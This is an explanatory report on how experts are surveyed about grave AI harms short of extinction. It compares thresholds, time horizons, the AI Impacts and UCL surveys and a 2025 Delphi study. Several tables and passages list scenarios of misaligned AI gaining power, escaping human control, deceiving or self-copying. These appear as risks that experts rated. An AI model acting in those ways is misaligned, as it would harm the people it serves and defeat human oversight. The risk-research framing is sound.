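# Expert opinion on serious AI harms short of extinction, and whether experts can agree on them

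## What counts as a grave harm, and how experts are asked about it

Expert opinion is one of the few kinds of evidence that governments have on how much damage artificial intelligence (AI) may do in the coming decades. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, but many of the harms that worry specialists have little or no history. Forecasters can use records of past losses from cybercrime, for example, but they have no such records for epidemics that began with an AI-designed virus or dictatorships that AI surveillance made impossible to overthrow. Researchers therefore rely on expert elicitation, which is any structured method of asking experts for judgements, often as probabilities, where data are thin.

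Some AI harms are everyday matters, such as a scam with a cloned voice or a hiring program that marks down women. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Grave non-existential harm falls between the two. It is harm on the scale of mass deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or lasting damage to political freedom, from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed five million people would qualify, as would a cyberattack that cut the power in several countries for a month, if the losses were high enough.

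The upper limit of the range is unclear because philosophers disagree about what makes a catastrophe existential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by what actually follows (ex post) or by humanity's prospects at the time (ex ante). Suppose a war kills half of humanity and civilisation takes three centuries to rebuild. The war would not be existential ex post, because civilisation recovered, but it might have been ex ante if recovery was in doubt just after the war.

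The older term "global catastrophic risk" covers much of the same ground but usually includes existential risks as well. It has no universally accepted definition, and according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*, a precise cut-off may be neither possible nor meaningful. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on the subject, proposed a rough cut-off of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage (Baum 2009, *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*).

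### Thresholds

Asking experts for the probability of a grave harm requires a threshold for what counts as one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set it at a million deaths or $100 billion when they questioned specialists in AI risk. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about two other sizes of disaster, one much smaller and one much larger.

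| Threshold | Used by | What falls within it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute | Anything from one large accident upwards |
| More than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses | Saeri and colleagues | Mass deaths, very large economic losses, comparable harm to rights or democracy, and threats to humanity's existence |
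| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Forecasting Research Institute | Roughly 800 million deaths or more, up to and including extinction |

The thresholds in the top two rows can be met by either deaths or economic damage, so the answer will tend to depend on whichever is easier to reach. In the smallest threshold, fifty deaths is the toll of a plane crash, well short of a grave harm in the sense above, while $100 billion is the cost of a very destructive hurricane. Dividing the damage by the deaths gives $2 billion per death, compared with $100,000 for the million-death threshold and $1 million for the one that Bostrom and Ćirković proposed. A high probability for the smallest threshold is therefore weak evidence about mass deaths, unless the respondents also describe the event they had in mind.

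The 10% threshold has the opposite problem, because it has no upper limit and so includes extinction. An expert who gives a 5% chance to a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity may be thinking mostly of extinction or hardly at all of it. We can tell only if the same expert also estimates the chance of extinction. If that estimate is 2%, the remaining 3% is the chance of a disaster of that size with survivors.

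Damage to political freedom is harder to classify because its severity depends on how long it lasts. An authoritarian government that falls after twenty years has done grave harm, but the country can recover. A government that uses AI to watch every citizen and replace every disloyal official might never fall, and if it ruled the whole world, humanity would have lost control of its future even if nobody had died. Lasting authoritarian rule therefore borders on existential harm. Saeri and colleagues put "authoritarian lock-in" at the top level of their severity scale, alongside a million deaths, and concede that it may belong nearer to 100 million. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked how many of the ten largest economies an existing democracy index will class as authoritarian in 2040. Anyone will be able to check the answer, but it won't distinguish a country that recovers in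 2045 from one that never does.

### Four ways of gathering expert judgement

In a one-off survey, researchers send the same questionnaire once to everyone in a chosen population. Most surveys of AI experts have drawn on people who publish at leading AI and computer science conferences, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The method is cheap and can reach thousands of people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists its usual weaknesses. Answers shift with the wording of the question (a framing effect) and stay close to any number the respondent has just seen (anchoring). Results are also distorted because people who are chosen for a study, or choose to answer, differ from those who do not (a selection effect). Murphy and colleagues add that a respondent with little time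 and no reward for accuracy may express a preference instead of a belief.

A Delphi study surveys experts in rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method in the early 1950s to get a reliable expert consensus where empirical evidence did not exist (Khodyakov, 2023). Experts answer anonymously and give reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and each expert may keep or revise their answer. Anonymity stops a famous name from swaying the others, and sharing reasons clears up differences caused only by a misread definition. But experts may also drift towards the majority without being persuaded, and the final figures don't show whether this happened. In a Delphi study, consensus means agreement that meets a stated threshold. For some of their ratings, Saeri and colleagues required, among other things, that at least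 90% of answers lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale.

Organisers of a forecasting panel question the same people repeatedly to see who changes their mind and when. The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and sends out a new survey every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about AI's impact that it put to panellists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. LEAP includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from AI companies, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments but usually no special knowledge of the field. Most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Every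 question has resolution criteria, which define in advance what will count as a yes. Some questions call for a conditional forecast, which is a probability on the assumption that something else happens, such as rapid AI progress by 2030.

LEAP also ties its panellists' pay to their accuracy using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. The classic example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% and writes 20% can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Writing 5% to sound reassuring raises the expected score to about 0.18, and writing 50% to sound the alarm raises it to 0.25.

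Experts can also give their views by writing a joint assessment report. A group of experts, often invited by governments, reads the published research, drafts chapters, debates them and agrees on a text. Climate scientists have worked this way for decades. The best-known example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which, according to Saeri and colleagues, covers threats ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control. Consensus here means that the group jointly accepts the text, even if its members privately hold very different views. Someone who puts a risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% can both sign a sentence that calls it serious. Readers get evidence and arguments that a table of percentages lacks, but they cannot tell from the agreed wording how widely the experts' opinions varied.

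### Time horizons

A probability of harm means little without a date, because the same belief can produce very different numbers over different periods. Suppose an expert thinks an AI disaster that kills a million people has a steady 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one such disaster over *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Counting from the start of 2027, this is about 5% over five years, 21% by the end of 2050 and 52% by the end of 2100.

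The yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant, because AI systems and the defences against them both change. An answer about 2050 therefore includes a guess about the technology as well as a guess about the harm. Conditional forecasts are one way to separate the two.

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon. They thought three years would tie experts too closely to what AI can do already, and that ten or fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without clearly making the answers more useful. Murphy and colleagues report that earlier surveys often used horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, but much of that work was about when AI would reach certain abilities rather than what damage it would do. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, but few other studies have covered grave harms several decades off. As a result, there is least evidence about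 harms that develop slowly, such as a gradual loss of political freedom, which might take a generation to show.

Long-range answers are also hard to check. Paying for accuracy cannot encourage careful forecasts for 2100, because the forecasters will not be alive to receive the money. Murphy and colleagues plan to examine whether people with good short-run records have different long-run views. If they do, policymakers might give those views more weight, though this assumes that skill at predicting the next two years carries over to the next fifty.

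### Mean, median and spread

In an invented group of 100 experts estimating the chance of some disaster by 2050, eighty say 5% and twenty say 80%. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, is 20%. The median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, is 5%. Neither figure describes a view the whole group shares. Nobody answered 20%, and the median would still be 5% if the twenty higher answers were all 99% or all 6%.

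Some common measures of spread, or how far apart the answers lie, would mislead here too. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the group from the 25th person to the 75th, is zero because everyone in that half answered 5%. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is 30 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 14% to 26%, and none of the hundred answers falls inside it. The interval only indicates how much the mean might move with a different sample of 100 experts from the same population, though readers often mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

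Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, which would give 5% for this group, while Saeri and colleagues report mean probabilities, which would give 20%. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median has done well in research on combining forecasts, and a few careless or exaggerated answers barely change it. But a decision-maker who thinks each of the hundred is equally likely to be right should prefer the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the alarmed minority is right matters a great deal.

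LEAP panellists each give a low, a middle and a high estimate of quantities such as the cost of cybercrime, so the researchers can separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts.

### What experts can agree on

The weakest form of agreement is that a risk exists, for example that AI could plausibly help someone start an epidemic. Two people can agree on this even if one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand.

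Experts can agree on how risks rank without agreeing on how probable each one is, and agreement on ranking is more useful to anyone with a limited budget. An expert who gives a disastrous cyberattack a 10% chance and a disastrous biological attack a 5% chance ranks them the same way as a colleague who gives 0.1% and 0.05%, though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. To compare the probabilities themselves, experts must first use the same threshold for harm and the same time horizon.

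People who agree on how likely a harm is may still disagree about what to do. Two people may both see a 10% chance that someone will use AI to seize power, but want opposite laws because one expects a licensing system to restrain the companies and the other expects it to give the state the means of control. Part of their disagreement is about facts. Saeri and colleagues distinguish empirical disagreements, which better evidence could in principle resolve, from normative ones, such as who ought to bear responsibility, which more data will not resolve. People can also agree on what to do when they agree on little else. Someone who fears a million deaths and someone who fears only a wave of fraud may both want companies to report serious AI incidents.

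## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the main evidence on what AI researchers fear over the next few decades. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran its first survey of this kind in 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It had 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

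*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the fullest account and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Much of it concerns when AI will match human abilities and whether it might wipe out humanity. The most useful question on harms short of extinction covers eleven scenarios. AI Impacts put it to a random subset of respondents to keep the questionnaire short, and 1,345 people answered. They rated whether each scenario deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

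| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
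| Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | More than 30% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | More than 30% |
| People spend time with AI systems instead of each other | More than 30% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals gain power and reduce the human role in decisions | More than 30% |
| Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | More than 30% |

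Grace and colleagues give exact shares for six scenarios and only a lower limit for the other five, so some of the last five rows may belong higher up. Counting only "extreme" answers would also change the order, putting economic inequality above engineered viruses.

The two scenarios at 73% come closest to grave harm short of extinction. An engineered virus could kill millions, and AI-assisted repression could do lasting damage to political freedom. But AI Impacts did not specify how severe the harm had to be, so a respondent worried about engineered viruses may have been thinking of a local outbreak or a global pandemic. The top item covers an even wider range, from a fake video of a film star to a stolen election.

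Ratings of concern are also ambiguous. A respondent can report high concern about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Someone who thinks deepfakes are certain but bearable might choose "substantial", and so might someone who sees a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic. The 73% figure is therefore the share of respondents who were worried, and it can't be used to estimate the probability of a million deaths.

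AI Impacts asked for probabilities in a question about what it calls high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such AI would exist one day and divided 100% between five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The median answer was 15% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the means were 18% and 9%. Because "on balance bad" describes the overall effect, it can exclude futures that include grave harm short of extinction. For example, a future in which AI cures most cancers and also helps someone kill five million people could still count as good on balance. Similarly, the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones could also have expected a disaster along the way.

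Respondents agreed more about AI safety research than about the speed of AI progress. About 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts defined this research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems. When AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

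All of these answers date from October 2023, and researchers' views can change quickly. The combined forecast in the 2022 survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060, and just over a year later that date was 2047. Researchers whose expectations changed that much may well have changed their minds about the dangers too. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that results from a 2024 round were coming soon, but they do not seem to have appeared.

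### What worries researchers most

Respondents to the AI Impacts questionnaire could say they were extremely concerned about all eleven scenarios. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The team, at University College London, used a large online archive of research papers to find people who had posted AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Just over three quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The respondents came from 92 countries,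 with the largest groups in the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation, 7% the effect on jobs and 3% existential risk. The remaining answers fell into dozens of categories, each below 6%, including bias, privacy, hype and the power of a few large companies. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people use it. They present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that politicians and the media give to existential risk.

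These percentages depend heavily on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of the sorting by hand after an automated method proved unhelpful, and accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The team counted "existential risk" (3.4%) separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Combining all five under one heading, such as AI systems that escape human control, would give 12%, or a little less if some answers carried two of the labels. That would make it the most common worry, though several answers under "safety" and "advanced AI" may have been about milder concerns.

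The categories are also hard to separate. The team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use and malicious use as intentional harm, but its sample answer for misuse is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds intentional. The existential category covers fear of "catastrophic or irreversible harm", so it may include people who had in mind a disaster that humanity would survive.

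Most answers were short and vague, which is a bigger problem for measuring concern about grave harm. Karanam notes that few people who worried about misuse described a particular use. The 11% who named malicious use could have been thinking of voice-cloning scams or of biological weapons, which differ in severity by many orders of magnitude. As a result, we can't tell from the survey how many researchers put a grave non-existential harm first.

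Researchers' main worries also varied with their expectations of the technology. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI with broadly human-level abilities, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought it inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% of those who thought it inevitable and 10% of those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define artificial general intelligence, so the two groups may have understood it differently.

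### Rating a harm and choosing one

In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of researchers expressed high concern about misinformation, while in the London survey 9% put it first. Both figures can be right because respondents rated each item in the first survey and chose only one in the second.

When respondents rate each scenario separately, the percentages can add up to more than 100%. The six exact figures from AI Impacts add up to 429%, so the average respondent was highly concerned about 4.3 of those six scenarios. At least 30% of respondents were highly concerned about each of the other five, which brings the average across the whole list to about six scenarios or more. If a question lets someone with six serious concerns name only one, their answer omits the other five.

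Asking researchers to choose a single top concern especially understates their concern about a harm that many of them rank second. If all 100 researchers in a survey thought an engineered pandemic deserved extreme concern, but each worried slightly more about something else, 100% would give the pandemic the highest rating and 0% would choose it as their top concern.

People filling in an empty answer box write down whatever comes to mind. A computer scientist who seldom thinks about biology might never mention engineered viruses there, but rate them as an extreme concern on seeing them in a list. A list can overstate concern, because it shows people dangers they had never considered and ticking one more box takes little effort.

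The two surveys may have reached different people, but the form of the question also seems to matter. O'Donovan and colleagues also gave their respondents a list of negative effects and let them select as many as they liked. Disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime came top, as they did in a British survey of the general public. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, a summary of a report in the journal *Nature*, puts the share of researchers who thought AI would worsen misinformation at 77%. If that figure comes from the list, as it appears to, the share within the same group of researchers was 77% with a list and 9% without one.

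The method changes the order of the harms as well as the size of the numbers. The categories below match only roughly.

| Harm | Highly concerned, from a list (AI Impacts, 2023) | Named as the main worry (O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation | 86% | 9% |
| Manipulation of opinion or people | 79% | 2% |
| Use by dangerous groups; malicious use | 73% | 11% |
| Economic inequality | 71% | 4% |
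| Loss of work | 47% | 7% |

Manipulation ranks second in the first column and last in the second column. Respondents who fear manipulation may have written about misinformation instead, which is similar and easier to name. Loss of work ranks higher in the second column, probably because AI Impacts described an extreme version, in which most people become economically powerless, while the London team counted any worry about jobs.

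Ratings are better evidence of which harms researchers take seriously, while single choices are better evidence of which they would put first. Only 3% named existential risk, but the other 97% may still take it seriously. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Similarly, the 73% figure for engineered viruses does not show that researchers would spend public money on them before anything else. Neither method gives a full ranking, which would require people to compare every harm at the same level of severity.

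### Smaller and earlier surveys

An earlier survey, by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2022, did specify how bad the harm would be. They asked researchers in language technology whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors to rebuild, so the question covers the most severe non-existential harms as well as extinction. But respondents could agree that a catastrophe was plausible without thinking it likely, and only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part.

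In Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 36% from three years earlier, because Field's statement is about what researchers should be concerned about. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely could still agree with it.

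The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 1,013 AI experts for a 2025 survey on the effects of AI over the next twenty years. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation. We can infer little from this about which harms the experts hoped regulation would prevent.

AI researchers are often both generally optimistic about AI and seriously worried about it. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both as high, about twice the share among the public (as cited by O'Donovan and colleagues). In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks.

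### How much the questions shaped the answers

Several researchers have objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster, and he disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems. O’Donovan and colleagues add that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the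 future and hides how uncertain they are.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question had mentioned extinction. Her team also tried out new questions on test respondents, who explained how they understood each one. On several topics, the team gave random groups different wordings to see whether the answers changed.

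This is a good answer for the eleven scenarios. The five with the highest exact figures don't require a machine that outperforms humans at everything, and Dietterich's complaint hardly applies to them. However, AI Impacts' own tests show that wording can change answers a great deal. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when they could do every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Answers also differed between people who named a year for a given probability and people who gave a probability for a given year. A 50% chance of AI matching humans at every task was 17 years away in the forecasts of those who named a year, and 34 years away in the forecasts of those who gave a probability.

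The answers about extinction were also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any AI advance, the mean probability was 16%. When it asked only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI, the mean was 19%. The second set of cases is part of the first, so its probability cannot be higher. Different people answered the two versions, but they were assigned at random, so the averages should have been consistent. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to picture.

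The medians were 5% and 10%, which makes the effect look larger than it was. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that hardly anyone answers 7%. The share who gave 10% or more went from 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

Grace and colleagues report no comparable test of wording for the eleven scenarios. The 73% for engineered viruses might be lower if respondents had also rated non-AI dangers, such as climate change or nuclear war, and reserved "extreme" for those. It might be higher if the question had described an outbreak in detail. Differences of a few points between scenarios therefore deserve little weight, but phrasing alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 86% and 47%.

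Some critics think the respondents were not alarmed enough. thezvi finds it absurd that researchers who see a real chance of human extinction should rank deepfakes first, and suggests that they may have had present-day AI in mind for one question and far more powerful systems for the other. Another possibility is that they expressed the usual concerns of their profession. Both explanations are speculative, but the first would matter for grave harms. The question did not specify which AI to consider, and respondents who picture today's chatbots will worry about different things from those who picture the AI of 2050.

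### Who paid and who answered

AI Impacts has taken money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders of the research. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk, which they believe takes attention away from other issues.

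Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone in particular. Much of the money went to paying respondents, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. She has also written an essay on the arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and has published the questions and anonymised data, so others can check for slanted analysis. These steps don't prevent funding from influencing which questions get asked. Funders who care most about extinction will tend to support surveys that ask about it, and this survey has several questions on extinction but only one on the eleven scenarios. This leaves a shortage of evidence about other grave harms, even if every published figure is accurate.

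Non-response may be the most serious weakness, since 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer. Few of those who started quit partway, although some critics suspected that the questions on extinction had put people off. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered the most skipped one. Many results are based on a small number of answers because AI Impacts showed most questions to only a random subset of respondents.

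It is harder to tell whether the people who never started the survey held different views. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people were less likely to take part or stay away because of their views on risk. Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with more than a thousand citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, but their answers about extremely bad outcomes were close to everyone else's.

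In the AI Impacts survey, only about 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole group, so the overall median is not due to respondents who were already deeply worried about AI.

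But the test assumes that people who ignored the survey resemble people who answered it without having thought much about the subject. Some may be more like Dietterich, who stayed away because of his strong views. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to give a reason, and two of the twelve who replied mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are, but their replies confirm that some occur.

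Among respondents, 73% were highly concerned about engineered viruses. The share among everyone invited would fall below half only if fewer than 46% of non-respondents felt the same way. For misinformation, that threshold is 44%, compared with 86% of respondents. Nothing in the comparisons that Grace and colleagues made suggests that the two groups differed by as much as 27 or 42 points, though such gaps are possible. Most researchers who published in these outlets were therefore probably highly concerned about both dangers in 2023. The exact percentages are much less certain than the usual margin of error suggests, because that margin, about two points for a sample of 1,345, doesn't account for who chose to answer.

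The same doubts apply more strongly to the London survey. AI Impacts notes that it had a lower response rate and reported no attempt to measure non-response bias, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection. They did not pay participants, whereas AI Impacts had found in a pilot study that offering $50 substantially raised the response rate. A figure such as 3% for existential risk could easily be two or three times too high or too low if one kind of researcher was more likely to write in the box.

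Dietterich's other criticism was that most people who fill in such surveys are not carrying out a careful risk analysis, which a better response rate would not have answered. Grace largely accepts this. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates, but argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses, and that those of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. That defence is strongest for questions about AI itself. How far an engineered virus would spread, or whether a dictatorship could use AI to last for generations, depends mostly on biology and politics, and researchers can publish at any of the five conferences without having studied either.

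## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues tried to avoid having AI researchers judge matters outside their field. For their Delphi study, published in June 2026, they recruited people who work on AI risks and had each of them rate only the risks they said they knew about. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at companies that build the most advanced AI systems. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk for large companies.

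The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. 214 people, or 79%, completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. A few are conditions that make other dangers worse, such as "governance failure", where regulation does not keep pace with AI, and "competitive dynamics", where developers racing each other release unsafe systems. The number of panellists with relevant expertise was lowest for environmental harm (34) and highest for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain (163).

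### From 100 points to a severity score

For each risk, experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies continue what they already do but add no new AI safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The scale described each level in ten areas of harm, including these three:

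| Level | Deaths | Direct financial loss | Democracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
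| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, gives a worked example in *Severity × Likelihood*. An expert puts 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. The expected severity is then (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55, roughly halfway between minor and substantial.

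The 5% chance of catastrophe contributes only 0.25 points, or a tenth, of that score, but it would account for most of the expected loss in money. A 5% chance of losing $100 billion adds $5 billion to the expected loss, while all the lesser outcomes together would add about $1.5 billion, even if each cost as much as its level allows. The score doesn't reflect this because each level is worth one point more than the level below, although the sums of money rise about a hundredfold.

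The actual results show the same effect. False information that AI systems spread by accident had an expected severity of 3.44, close to the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks. But experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. The probability of catastrophe is more useful than expected severity for assessing grave harms.

### The results

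Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability above 10% of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. In the table, "dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons development or self-copying that could cause mass harm, and "misalignment" means AI systems acting against human goals or values.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
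| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, for a total of five risks, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

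The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples from their data and measuring how much the mean varied. Another set of experts could easily have produced a different order for the leading risks, and false information might have fallen below 10%. The estimate for environmental harm needs even more caution because at most 34 people rated it. If one of them had moved from 0% to 50%, the mean would have shifted by about 1.5 percentage points.

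The panel expected mitigations to cut the probability for competitive dynamics by more than half, and for power centralisation by about 40%. Experts may think it is easier to slow a race between companies than to reverse a concentration of wealth. But they did not all have the same policies in mind. One panellist who rated power centralisation assumed that mitigations would target safety and leave competition between companies alone. Another, rating competitive dynamics, imagined AI developers forming a jointly owned insurance company that set minimum standards for its members. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of mitigations short because they feared that specific details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people's answers. They accept that this made the comparison between the two scenarios less precise.

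A figure such as 21% is the average number of points out of 100 that experts put on "catastrophic". MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the project's charts, wrongly describes such figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". Experts could divide their points among the levels. If every expert had put 21 points on catastrophe, the mean would be 21% even though they all thought catastrophe unlikely.

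### Why the probabilities cannot be added up

The 24 estimates cannot be added to get the probability of at least one catastrophe, because eighteen risks at more than 10% and six at more than 5% total over 210%. Treating the risks as independent also gives a misleading figure. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

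The risks are far from independent, and one disaster can count under several of them. Suppose a company rushing to beat its rivals releases a model that can design viruses, no regulator has the power to stop the release, and a terrorist uses the model to start an epidemic. The same deaths would count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the separate figures into one.

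The experts disagreed about how to rate a risk that causes harm through other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms, including unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating, arguing that it does little harm to society by itself because any damage would belong under the risks that follow from it. The difference between two risks' figures may therefore partly reflect how raters handled this overlap.

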